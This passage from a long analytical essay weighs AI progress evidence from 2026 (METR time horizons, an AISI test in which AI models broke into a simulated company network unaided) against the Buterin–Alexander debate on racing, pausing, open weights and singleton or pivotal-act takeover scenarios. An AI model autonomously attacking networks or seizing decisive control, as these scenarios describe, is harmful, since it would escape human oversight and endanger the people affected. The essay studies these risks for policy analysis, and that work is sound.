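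That supports his critics more on how soon AI will become dangerous than on whether it will advance suddenly. Time horizons have grown faster, but without any obvious jump. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. METR's November figure is close to her January forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in between. The gains are also uneven. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the results useful. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds the speed-up mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

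A sudden advance would most likely come from AIs improving AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far this had gone at the company, and Newsroom America reports that AI may be doubling the pace of progress there. If so, and if pace rises in proportion to effort, AI already contributes about as much to that progress as Anthropic's staff do. That would be close to the point Bostrom called the crossover, after which he expected AI's growth to drive further growth.

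Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, was more cautious. The assessment made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow. A doubling with no sign of a bottleneck rules out the strictest view, that a shortage of computing power would have prevented any such gain, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, admits that nobody knows what happens when there is far more talent than computing power, and writes that self-improvement "could fizzle out completely for lack of compute, or it could go vertical".

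Anthropic kept METR from publishing most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. A company worried about a race has good reason to do this, but the secrecy makes it harder for rivals to keep up, and Buterin's defensive strategy depends on their doing so.

The clearest evidence on attack and defence came in December from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes two OpenAI models attacking a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in on every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counts 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

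Steady improvement can produce what looks like a leap from never succeeding to always succeeding. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80 per cent of the time succeeds in about 1 per cent of attacks, and one that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time succeeds in about 82 per cent. The evidence here supports the critics, because defenders who learn from successful attacks may see almost none until nearly all attacks succeed.

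The test is weaker evidence about whether defence can work once both sides have AI. Zero Energy had no active defenders, the models had extra access at the start because of a setup error, and AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. Nobody had used an equally good model to look for vulnerabilities first, and Buterin had predicted that attackers would do well in that situation.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which AISI consulted when it built its harder test networks, says organizations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin reports. Buterin would probably approve, since each organization would be strengthening its own defences. It is unclear whether they can do so fast enough.

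AISI could test Buterin's claim more directly by giving the defenders an AI too. A team could use the best model from six months earlier to harden a copy of Zero Energy, and the newest model could then attack it. If defenders usually held out when they were six or even twelve months behind, open competition would look much safer, at least in computer security. If they lost even with the same model as the attacker, spreading AI more widely would mostly help attackers.

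The other thing to watch is the gap between the leading developer and the rest as AI takes over more of the research. If progress keeps accelerating and competitors stay within two or three months, the developers are still close together, like the horses in Buterin's comparison, though even a lead that short would give a larger advantage as the doubling time shrinks. If the gap grows to a year, one company could have a decisive strategic advantage before anyone has tested the defences.

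## Whether a careful group should race for the lead

If one developer can get so far ahead that nobody else's defences make a difference, who leads matters a great deal. Some people who fear an AI takeover conclude that the most careful companies should try to stay in front. Scott Alexander defended a version of this view in *Against SURA*, which he posted on LessWrong in autumn 2026. Buterin replied on 28 November with *Contra Scott on SURA*. Both dislike the race, but they disagree about what careful people should do if they can't stop it.

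### What Alexander defends

In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Alexander says supporters of SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") make three demands. AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop, whatever they expect their competitors to do. Their employees should quit, including those who work on safety and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. Countries that take the danger seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if a country such as China carries on. Alexander complains that SURA's supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway.

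His own first choice, which he calls Plan A, is a global pause. He has long used "pause" to mean a mutual one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an imaginary dialogue, Alexander has a supporter explain repeatedly that China would stop training new models too, and that people everywhere could go on using existing ones, while the opponent keeps replying that China would race ahead. The supporter admits that there are better objections, such as China refusing to sign, or signing and cheating. Critics raised much the same objections to a detailed proposal for a negotiated slowdown in July 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, listed first among their objections that America would never do it and that China would never do it.

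Plan C is Alexander's name for everything short of a global pause. Buterin summarizes the version he objects to in four steps:

1. The careful companies race now, and get as far ahead of the careless ones as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree to pause among themselves.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI safe.
4. They release it just before the careless companies catch up.

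Alexander thinks Plan A probably won't happen, so a large share of the futures that turn out well will come through Plan C. People should therefore avoid helping Plan A in ways that ruin Plan C. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan A needs public alarm, informed politicians and technology for checking that everyone has stopped, while Plan C needs people inside the companies who take alignment seriously. If those people all resign and the race continues, the least careful will build superintelligence.

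Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who holds some combination of four beliefs: that alignment is close to hopeless, at least in a race; that building superintelligence in these conditions is wrong whatever the consequences; that racing wastes time the world needs; and that resignations help bring about a pause.

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) adds that safety takes money and time. Only a company with a lead and some market power can watch its models more closely during training, or delay when something looks risky. He expects that if the leaders stopped, the followers would catch up and take more risks. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

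Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. If he is right, the companies have less reason to stop today, but governments have three years to negotiate a pause before survival depends on who is ahead.

### Why Buterin thinks the plan defeats itself

Buterin considers two common forecasts about AI and doesn't think either naturally leads well-intentioned groups to race for the lead. If AI will "only" be as important as the industrial revolution, he thinks the natural response is to share it with all humanity, because people outside Europe suffered in the nineteenth century when they faced industrialized opponents. If superintelligence might destroy the world within three years, he thinks the natural response is horror that people who believe this are building it at full speed.

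He then compares Plan C with a tweet by Suhail, an American technology entrepreneur, which he finds domineering and jingoistic. He grants that Alexander's tone is wise and careful, but thinks the two plans are "functionally" the same, because in both the good guys speed up to get there first.

From a rival's point of view, he is right. A Chinese official can see an American company widening its lead but can't see whether its directors mean to stop later, so the official has the same reason to speed up either way. The plans differ in that a nationalist would keep the lead, while Alexander wants the companies to use it to pause and work on safety. That difference is large if they do pause, but Buterin doubts they will.

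His main objection is that several groups may reason the same way. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he fears that companies that call themselves safety-focused would come to see faster work or weaker safeguards at other companies as threats, even if all of them claimed to be protecting the public. To protect their leads, they would become more secretive and trust fewer others.

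The history of the industry gives this some support, since people worried about the race have twice added a strong competitor to it. OpenAI's founders meant it partly as a safer alternative to Google's AI work, and several of its staff later left to found Anthropic, which they meant to be safer than OpenAI.

A company's belief that it is careful is also poor evidence that it is. Suppose half of all AI companies are careful, and that all the careful ones and nine in ten of the careless ones believe they are. A company that believes it is careful then has a 53 per cent chance of being right, barely above the 50 per cent chance for any company. Alexander doesn't have to rely on the companies' own word, though. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long criticism on LessWrong, CA23 (2026) concedes that Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's, and that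 the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

Distrust between careful companies would also shorten the pause. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B and four months ahead of C, and all three advance at the same speed. If A stops alone, B catches up in a month. If B stops too, they have four months before C catches up with A, but this works only if each believes the other has really stopped. Buterin fears that by the time the pause matters most, the two will have spent years treating each other as dangerous.

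Even a successful pause might not be enough. EconoTimes reports that Buterin thinks Plan C depends on people being able to align a powerful system, separate its capabilities from its safety, and keep control of it under great pressure. Alexander could reply that every plan without a global pause depends on something like this, since the careless companies would also have to align their AI, with less time and less interest in doing it.

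Buterin attributes the disagreement to a change in thinking around the Bay Area's AI companies, from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) describes the older ideals, including open-source software and internet protocols that anyone can use without permission. He thinks people now argue mainly about which companies, countries or elites should be in control. He also complains that plans to share the wealth from AI tend to exclude people in other countries. For instance, a company might pay a dividend to Americans and leave most of the world with no legal claim to anything.

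The complaint about wealth is a good test of whether a plan really includes everyone. But when he calls Plan C "the exact opposite" of Alexander's old ideals, he ignores the order of Alexander's preferences. Alexander's first choice is a pause that binds every government, which is about as large a coalition as anyone could propose.

Alexander made this point himself in a reply on X a few days later, in a passage that Pace reproduces. He accepts that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause, but denies that the better side must then "unilaterally surrender". This is consistent with his 2017 essay on asymmetric weapons, which did not rule out force. His reply also narrows the argument to whether a careful company that stops alone has surrendered anything worth keeping.

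### Whether stopping alone would help

Alexander offers four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to withdraw halfway through an election. He hates war, but wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army. He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but doesn't want any country to disarm while its enemies stay armed. He thinks Twitter is terrible, but stays on it so as not to leave it to bad people. He admits that none of these comparisons is perfect.

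These comparisons share a weakness, because neither voting for the Democrats nor sending a shell to Ukraine risks killing everyone. The nuclear comparison comes closest, but keeping existing warheads is like keeping existing AI models, while training a stronger model is more like testing a new kind of bomb that might set fire to the atmosphere.

Pace replies with comparisons in which joining the race is itself harmful. In one, an addictive social network called TwitBook is killing its users, and some well-meaning people build an equally deadly competitor, FaceSpace, hoping to make it safe once everyone has switched to it. In another, a Mexican militia plans to overthrow the government before the drug cartels can, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the militia or arrest it too.

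The FaceSpace story is a good answer to Alexander. The militia story is less helpful because it includes a government able to arrest both sides. Such a government would make Plan A possible, and Alexander is asking what to do without one.

Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that people need a fallback, but doubts that the two plans conflict as much as Alexander supposes. He thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, by different amounts. He also thinks that racing uses up time everyone needs and that people who quit and raise the alarm clearly do some good. Extreme forms of SURA might damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help even that plan, though he admits he is unsure.

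Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander chose to attack the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, would have one leading company announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps smaller capabilities research too. The company would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating one that fits everyone, and move its staff to alignment and products. If nobody else paused, it would resume training.

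This keeps much of what Alexander wants to protect, because the careful people still have jobs and the company loses only part of its lead. Irving also rejects the idea that it would be simpler for companies to promise to stop if others do. A company can stop its own training without judging its rivals, but under such a promise it would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether they had met the condition, and companies rarely act on that kind of evidence.

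A rough calculation shows when it is better for the careful companies to stop than to race. Let *p* be the chance of a global pause if they keep racing, and *g* the chance that things go well if there is a pause. Let *c* be the chance that things go well without a pause if the careful companies race, and *d* the chance if they stop. Stopping is better if it raises the chance of a global pause by more than (1 − *p*)(*c* − *d*)/(*g* − *d*). The table assumes that *p* is 10 per cent and *g* is 90 per cent. The other figures are only illustrations.

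| Situation | *c* | *d* | Increase needed in the chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful companies quit for good, and matter a lot | 60% | 50% | 22.5 points |
| They pause as Irving suggests, and lose a quarter as much | 60% | 57.5% | 6.9 points |
| They quit for good, but alignment is nearly hopeless in a race | 15% | 13% | 2.3 points |

Alexander's position is reasonable in the first case, since it's hard to believe that a few companies could raise the chance of a global pause by 22 points by closing. In the second case, someone who thinks governments and competitors would notice might well prefer to pause. People who expect alignment to fail need only a very small political effect to justify stopping, which helps explain why SURA appeals most to them. If Mowshowitz is right that moderate versions also help Plan C, *d* is higher than *c* and stopping is worthwhile even if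 it doesn't change the chance of a global pause.

### Open models as a check on the leaders

Buterin also sympathizes with developers in China and elsewhere who publish their models' weights. Under Plan C, the careful companies have reason to fear these developers. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the leader's, a careless company can start from it, and a pause among the leaders can't last long.

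In *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) separates two kinds of openness. An open-weight developer publishes the trained model for anyone to run, while an open-source developer also publishes the training data and code, so others can study and reproduce the work. Most of the best-known open models are only open-weight. Their users don't depend on the company that made the model, but they can't see everything that went into it, so they would have trouble finding out whether somebody had trained it to favour its makers.

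Buterin has supported open models for some time. In a statement quoted by CoinGape, he called open models on consumer hardware "an important hedge" against a future in which a few central servers control human thought. He also proposed exempting small models from regulation. Large technology companies made a related case in an open letter published by Microsoft (2026). The signatories admitted that developers can't control weights after releasing them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

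The programmer Simon Willison reads the letter as an attempt to prevent American restrictions on open models. He was surprised that it supported distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another. Closed companies call some of the developers who do this "distillation attackers", a label Buterin finds hard to take seriously. Distillation makes it harder for a leader to stay ahead, because rivals can use the output of every model it sells to train their own. Buterin sees this as a check on concentrated power, but for someone counting on Plan C, it uses up the months the companies meant to spend on alignment.

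Alexander also sees the appeal of open models, so he and Buterin are closer here than on Plan C. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he writes that open weights are the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and that they might one day separate "free yeomen" from "corporate serfs". But he worries that with open weights, nobody can refuse service to criminals.

The best argument for a closed lead comes from recent news in cryptography. By 3 December, American security agencies had issued a joint statement on recent advances in codebreaking and cybersecurity, and eight large companies had joined the government in urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concluded that AI will break things in ways nobody has thought of, and that some of the results could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large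 lead. A lead gives everyone else time to replace vulnerable encryption, but until they do, only the leader can break it, and Buterin doesn't want anyone to hold that position.

The check also depends on only a few companies. In Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models, the early entries come mostly from Meta and the French company Mistral, but every entry from February to August 2026 comes from one of two Chinese companies, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Either could stop publishing its models, or its government could make it stop. People would keep the models they had already downloaded, but those would soon fall behind.

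Buterin knows that some readers fear superintelligence more than he does and trust open weights less. For them he suggests what EconoTimes calls a "transparent sandbox", which would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organization controlled them all. A language model processes text through a long series of layers, so sites in three countries could each hold a third of the layers, do their part of the calculation and send the result to the next site. If each word-piece needed a round trip of a fifth of a second, a 1,000-piece answer would take over three minutes longer, which would be too slow for most chatbot customers but might be acceptable to a safety laboratory.

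Each site could stop the model by refusing to take part, much as each signatory could in Buterin's emergency brake, and a thief would have to steal from all three. But the sites would also have to train the model together, because otherwise whoever trained it would have a complete copy. The arrangement also wouldn't stop a fourth country from building its own model.

Buterin gives employees more choice than Alexander's definition of SURA does. Someone who thinks their company is doing something too dangerous can leave and say why in public, move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or simply leave the field with dignity. A reader could agree with both men on these points, since Alexander mostly attacks a demand that whole companies and countries stop, while Buterin mostly defends people who personally decide not to take part.

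### Whether Plan C would create a singleton

CA23 infers from Anthropic's behaviour that its real strategy is to race to the strongest AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment, and finally gamble on a pivotal act. If this inference is correct, the plan resembles the one MIRI described in 2017.

Alexander's fallback is less definite. Unlike a singleton, the companies in Plan C could not stop rivals from threatening their position during the pause, so they would have to finish before those rivals caught up.

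| Arrangement | Who decides | For how long | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C during the pause | Heads of a few companies | Until a rival catches up | Any other company, and any government |
| Plan C followed by a pivotal act | Whoever directs the strongest AI | As long as they choose to keep control | Nobody, if the AI is strong enough |
| Plan A | Governments that sign a treaty | As long as the treaty holds | Governments, but not the companies under them |
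| Bostrom's singleton | One agency at the top | Possibly for ever | Nobody who could threaten it |

What the careful companies do after releasing their safe AI matters most, because the careless companies would still be a few days or weeks from building an unsafe one. The careful companies could give their rivals the method and hope they use it. They could use their AI to strengthen everyone's defences, which would be d/acc with a few companies in charge. Or they could use it to stop the others by force. EconoTimes reports that Buterin takes Plan C to include a worldwide halt to rival development, but his own four-step summary and the words he quotes from Alexander both end with the release of the AI.

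Plan C therefore does not have to end in a singleton, but it would put a few people in a position to create one and let them decide later whether to do so. They would have this power without the consent of anyone outside the companies, and by the time they decided, it might be too late for others to object.

Plan A would require a broader kind of central power to enforce the pause in every country. Even so, Buterin prefers a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He seems to object much less to a narrow, shared and visible power over one technology than to a private power that could grow to cover everything. Bostrom might still call such a treaty a mild singleton.

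The length of the lead also matters. CA23 predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead time to use. At METR's latest doubling time, a developer one month ahead has AI about 1.2 times as capable as its nearest rival's, which is far too small an advantage to dominate anyone. A month is also very little time to solve alignment, unless AI systems can do most of the work. A year's lead would give the careful companies a real chance to make their AI safe, but it would also bring them much closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Alexander's argument requires a lead long enough for alignment research but too short for conquest, and there may be no length that meets both conditions.

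### Evidence that would favour each side

The companies have begun to supply some evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the first large stage of building it, by at least six weeks, until January, though smaller research continues. The delay is fairly close to what Irving proposed, but Amodei didn't make it depend on what other companies do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

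A delay that short does almost nothing by itself, so its value depends on how others respond. If OpenAI or Google announced a similar delay and cited Anthropic's as a reason, Irving's case would look much stronger. If they used the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, that would support Alexander's warning about stopping alone. Resignations are harder to judge, but people who want more of them should be able to point to a law or a company decision that would not have happened otherwise.

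Buterin's prediction about rival groups can also be tested. He would be right to worry if companies that call themselves careful kept finding reasons why the others don't qualify, or if one gained a comfortable lead and then put off the promised pause. Alexander would have a good answer if the companies signed an agreement now, while none of them is close to superintelligence, that set out when they would stop and let outsiders check compliance. If any company that met published safety standards could join, including Chinese ones, the agreement would also pass Buterin's test that a rule should work when everyone follows it. Without an agreement, the leader will have to decide whether to stop when it has the most to lose by stopping.

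## How far the early exposure explains the program

Buterin used Alexander's own ethics to argue against Alexander's fallback plan. Buterin calls them his "Scottian metaethics", and asks how he would work on AI safety if he feared superintelligence more but kept them. It would be easy to conclude that he built d/acc out of what he had read when he was young. But he had also spent years running a network meant to work without a central authority, received a fortune he never asked for, and published d/acc in the middle of a public quarrel about AI. Each of these might explain the program, and each explanation predicts something different:

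- If rationalist writing gave him the danger and crypto gave him the remedy, it should be possible to trace the remedy to Ethereum alone.
- If he already distrusted central power and would have reached much the same program anyway, most of d/acc should make sense even without the threat of an AI takeover.
- If the Shiba Inu windfall mattered most, he should have become interested in defence only after 2021, through his work on pandemics.
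- If he was mainly responding to the events of 2022 and 2023, the main ideas should be hard to find in anything he said earlier.

### What the rationalists gave him besides the danger

Buterin got much of his picture of the danger from rationalists, as his borrowings from Yudkowsky in 2015 and 2016 show. He also credits effective altruists with the central idea of the remedy, differential technology development. His refusal to trust a small group of good people probably owes something to Alexander too.

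The best evidence for this comes from early 2024, when he told 80,000 Hours that an old "Scott Alexander / Yudkowskian mindset" had informed his thinking for years. He summed it up as acting in ways you would find acceptable if the opposite team did the same. He had no quarrel with Alexander at the time, so the remark supports what he wrote in 2026, when he had a reason to exaggerate the influence.

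The rule works against most plans for a careful group to take control of AI. An American who wants an American company to get far ahead would not accept the same plan from a Chinese one. Buterin reasoned this way in the 2024 interview when he asked people to imagine picking a major government at random, such as the American, Russian or Chinese one, to take over the world. He had made a similar point in *My techno-optimism*, where he asked whether e/acc supporters who were enthusiastic about military technology were betting everything on America staying good.

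Still, Buterin made both of his statements about Alexander's influence after d/acc. His 2023 essay names neither Alexander nor Yudkowsky, and it mentions MIRI's Rob Bensinger only for a chart of how likely various people think an AI catastrophe is. D/acc also differs in part from Alexander's idea of an asymmetric weapon, which favours people who are right, because a d/acc technology such as an air filter protects everyone in the room, including those who are wrong.

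### Whether he would have got there anyway

When Wiblin said that a happy childhood in Australia had probably made him trust authority, Buterin answered that he was "from Mother Russia". He said Vladimir Putin's government already uses facial recognition to find protesters afterward. He also saw some merit in Peter Thiel's saying that AI centralizes and crypto decentralizes.

Buterin was already promoting a small-scale version of d/acc in 2019. In an interview Wiblin and Harris published that year, he recommended "social key recovery" for cryptocurrency. A user keeps a master key and gives other keys to friends, a majority of whom can replace the master key if the user loses it. If a thief steals the master key, a savings account that delays withdrawals by a day gives the friends time to cancel the thief's withdrawal. This makes the money safer without relying on a bank or government to protect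 it.

Much of the 2023 program would also make sense without the threat from AI. Buterin wrote that d/acc "applies well" even if concerns about AI turn out to be largely unfounded. People would still want clean air, secure computers and ways to prove who they are without giving up their privacy. He had long hoped for a compromise he found in a book by David Friedman, in which governments watch more and more of the physical world but cryptography keeps life online private. By 2023 he feared this compromise was becoming less likely, partly because the companies and governments that control central points of the internet were using them to spy on people or shut them out.

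Without the rationalists, though, Buterin would have had little reason to propose an emergency brake on the world's computers or merging with AI, or to argue with supporters of a singleton. These parts make d/acc an answer to AI takeover. Others in crypto shared his distrust but did not produce such an answer. Buterin recalled that many of the Ethereum people he spoke to earlier in 2023 could not see the point of their work while AI was doing "this whole totally crazy thing".

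The two influences are also hard to separate because they reached him through some of the same people. Jeff Coleman, a friend from Toronto who worked on Ethereum, was a great fan of the decision theories that rationalists discuss. In 2019 Buterin named Coleman as the other person, besides himself, who actively promoted concern for the long-term future among Ethereum's developers. By then Buterin was deliberately bringing the two groups together. He wanted Ethereum to be a "broader philosophical community", and invited Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, to speak at its conference.

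### What the windfall changed

In 2019 Buterin said his four biggest donations had probably gone to the Against Malaria Foundation, GiveDirectly (which gives cash to poor people), MIRI, and Aubrey de Grey's SENS Research Foundation, which works on ageing. None of these groups was preparing for new pandemics. After the windfall he funded open-source work on airborne disease through Balvi, and by November 2023 this was the most practical part of his program. In the essay he listed projects he had funded, including research on germ-killing ultraviolet light and cheap equipment for testing air. He compared them to the work of nineteenth-century engineers who defeated cholera by cleaning up the water.

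This work also gave him his best example of a defence that makes "the sledgehammer of social compulsion" unnecessary. He thanked Balvi's volunteers for commenting on the essay.

The memecoin windfall explains some of Buterin's confidence that defence can work, and much of the program's detail. But it arrived during Covid, which might have turned his attention to clean air anyway. He was already looking for ways to protect people from engineered diseases without surveillance in 2019, when he suggested that people might leave cities. The same coins also paid for FLI's campaigns, so spending them did not lead everyone to d/acc.

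### Why he published in November 2023

Events shortly before the essay best explain the program's timing and name. The name is a variation on e/acc, and Buterin opened the essay with Andreessen's manifesto and the OpenAI dispute. He told 80,000 Hours that the OpenAI crisis was one trigger and that others had come just before it. He also remembered the year leading up to early 2023 as a "sea change" in AI. During that period, ChatGPT came out and Microsoft's Bing chatbot alarmed people by calling a user its enemy.

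Buterin probably did not work out the program in response to OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman. He published the essay ten days after the firing, but later said that it had taken a long time and was the longest single piece he had written, apart from two technical guides that he had revised repeatedly. If he started only after the firing, he wrote 10,000 words and collected comments from at least eight people in ten days, which would have been hard unless he already knew most of what he wanted to say.

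Some parts of the program already existed. Buterin had published a long review of Community Notes a few months earlier. The notes to his 2022 interview, *Vitalik on science, his philanthropy and effective altruism*, cover pandemic prevention, existential risk and new voting methods, but do not present them as one program.

The connection between Buterin's beliefs about crypto and his beliefs about AI safety seems to be new in 2023. He said he had wanted to make sure that they did not rest on incompatible assumptions. People in crypto generally assume that power is safest when nobody has much of it, but many plans for AI safety need somebody with enough power to stop everyone else.

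Buterin also had a more practical motive. Bitcoin's creator put a newspaper headline about bank bailouts into its first block in 2009, but by 2023 Buterin thought people were more worried about war and AI than about banks. He offered d/acc to blockchain supporters as "a more modern and broader narrative". Because he has devoted his career to Ethereum, he has an interest in finding that cryptography can help save the world. That interest may have made his argument more attractive to him, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

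### Effective altruism after FTX

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's biggest donors. The exchange collapsed in November 2022 because he had secretly let his trading firm use customers' money. A jury convicted him of fraud less than four weeks before Buterin published *My techno-optimism*, yet Buterin does not mention FTX in the essay.

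When FTX failed, Buterin called the collapse "a huge tragedy" but said that blockchains and the financial programs running on them had worked "flawlessly" (Fortune, 2022). According to Fortune's headline, he thought the collapse validated the view that "centralized anything" is suspect. An event can validate only a view that someone already holds, so this is better evidence that FTX confirmed his distrust of centralization than that it caused it.

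FTX had a clearer effect on how he saw effective altruism. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2021 he had "fully identified as EA". In 2024 he still believed the core ideas, including that a problem affecting a billion people matters a thousand times more than one affecting a million. But he now preferred what he called the "milder internet version" of the movement, which he had learned about from LessWrong, *Slate Star Codex* and GiveWell, to the one people practised in person, especially in Berkeley.

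Buterin said that both Yudkowsky and Alexander had warned in their writing that feeling sure of being right does not justify breaking ordinary moral rules. He also remembered the online movement as staying out of politics, on the grounds that 10,000 campaigners on each side of an issue mostly cancel each other out. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, gave heavily to politicians and apparently broke rules to do it.

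This account is convenient for Buterin because it leaves the writers he admires blameless. It has some basis, since Alexander was arguing against lying for a good cause as early as 2014. But Buterin remembers the politics as slightly simpler than it was. In 2019 he saw benefits in effective altruists' reluctance to take political action, but he also considered it one of the movement's weaknesses and thought they could do more. His dislike of political campaigns by people who fear AI, which he later directed at FLI, may therefore have grown after FTX.

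Buterin thought it made sense to send bed nets wherever people need them most, because giving them away can hardly do harm. When it is hard to tell whether an action will do more good than harm, he saw wisdom in the conservative advice to look after the family and country one understands. He warned AI-safety people against thinking that being right entitles them to "break the glass" and do what they would not accept from others. He thought the people responsible at FTX, and probably at OpenAI, had acted in ways they would not want their worst enemies to copy. He used Alexander's rule to explain what had gone wrong in these two recent crises.

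### Contact, money and agreement

The acknowledgments show that Buterin was in touch with people who worked on AI risk. Tallinn commented on both the 2016 and 2023 essays, and Soares commented on the 2023 one. But Buterin thanked eight people by name in 2023, and only these two were prominent in AI safety. The other six included Juan Benet, founder of a decentralized file storage company; Karl Floersch, an Ethereum developer; and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's investment firm. The list is better evidence that Buterin wanted criticism from all sides than that any of these people gave him the idea.

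Commenting on a draft does not imply agreement either. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a book calling for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence. Their proposal is much closer to a treaty than to d/acc's main program, although Buterin also favours some limits on advanced hardware.

His donations to MIRI are also weak evidence that he supported its strategy. He told 80,000 Hours that he tends to "half-ass every charity philosophy" at once, much as he combines advice from different diets by eating less sugar, eating more vegetables and sometimes skipping a meal. In 2019 he described himself as a pluralist who looks for actions that seem good however the big uncertainties turn out. He could therefore have funded MIRI's research because it might prove useful, without wanting one careful project to get ahead of everyone else.

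This habit of hedging may explain d/acc as well as his reading does. He was unsure how dangerous AI was, how soon it would become dangerous, and whether governments would make things worse. Cleaner air and more secure computers are worth having whatever the answers to nearly all of those questions, whereas a singleton is a good idea only if several uncertain judgements are right.

### People with similar influences

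If contact with rationalists and experience of decentralized technology were enough to produce d/acc, other people should have arrived at it too. After FTX failed, Inside Philanthropy's *FTX Collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried’s Wealth Vaporized. Where Does Effective Altruism Stand?* (2022) warned effective altruists about depending on supporters in volatile industries. It named Buterin, Tallinn and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the crypto exchange BitMEX. The public record shows what such donors funded better than it shows why, but several people make useful comparisons:

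| Person | Contact with AI-risk ideas | Decentralized technology | Approach to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Early MIRI donor, co-founder of FLI | Helped write Skype | Funds safety research, supports a pause, invested in Anthropic |
| Jed McCaleb | Gave XRP to MIRI | Created Mt. Gox, co-founded Ripple | Funds research towards brain-inspired AGI |
| Wei Dai | Long-time writer on LessWrong | Proposed a digital currency that Bitcoin's creator cited | Expects AI to favour attack |
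| Marc Andreessen | Publicly rejects the case for AI takeover | Invests in crypto companies | Build as fast as possible |

Tallinn's background is the closest match to Buterin's. Skype, which Tallinn helped build, originally passed calls through its users' computers, and Buterin noted in 2016 that Tallinn had proposed using blockchains to solve global coordination problems. Tallinn also lived in Soviet Estonia until he was 19, while Buterin left Russia at six, so a childhood under a bad government cannot fully explain why their views differ. Perhaps Tallinn fears AI more than he fears whoever might control it. Buterin also had to spend years keeping a public network from falling under one person's control, which Tallinn never had to do.

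McCaleb had a crypto fortune and supported MIRI years before Buterin's first large gift, but he later funded work towards AGI. Andreessen shares much of Buterin's hostility to central control of AI, but not his fear of an AI takeover. This suggests that distrust of central control, without the rationalists' fear of takeover, can lead to a position much closer to e/acc.

Wei Dai, who like Buterin had thought hard about both cryptography and AI, was sceptical of d/acc and disagreed with him about its main assumption. According to Wiblin, Dai accepted Buterin's framing of the problem but expected AI to speed up every kind of science at once. If even one of the resulting technologies greatly favoured attack, that might be enough to destroy civilization. Buterin replied that strong defences in one field can make up for weak ones in another. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he was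 not sure that warfare as a whole favours attack more than it did a thousand years ago.

### What documents could settle it

Most of the evidence for early influence comes from what Buterin remembered after 2023. Older documents would be more reliable, and some of them probably still exist:

- His forum posts and articles from 2011 to 2014 might show whether he distrusted central power before he read Yudkowsky or Alexander. A post from those years that applied this distrust to AI would be particularly valuable.
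- Letters between him and MIRI or Tallinn from around 2014 to 2017 might show whether he knew that MIRI hoped for one leading project, and whether he objected.
- A dated account of what he read, and when, could resolve the mismatch between his memory of Alexander as a teenage hero and the dates of the essays he names.
- Drafts of *My techno-optimism*, with the reviewers' comments, would show what Soares and Tallinn persuaded him to change.

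The drafts would also help show how much the OpenAI crisis mattered. If Buterin wrote his warning about small groups before 17 November 2023, the board's failure only gave him a better example. If he added it in the following ten days, the crisis contributed more to d/acc than his earlier writing suggests.
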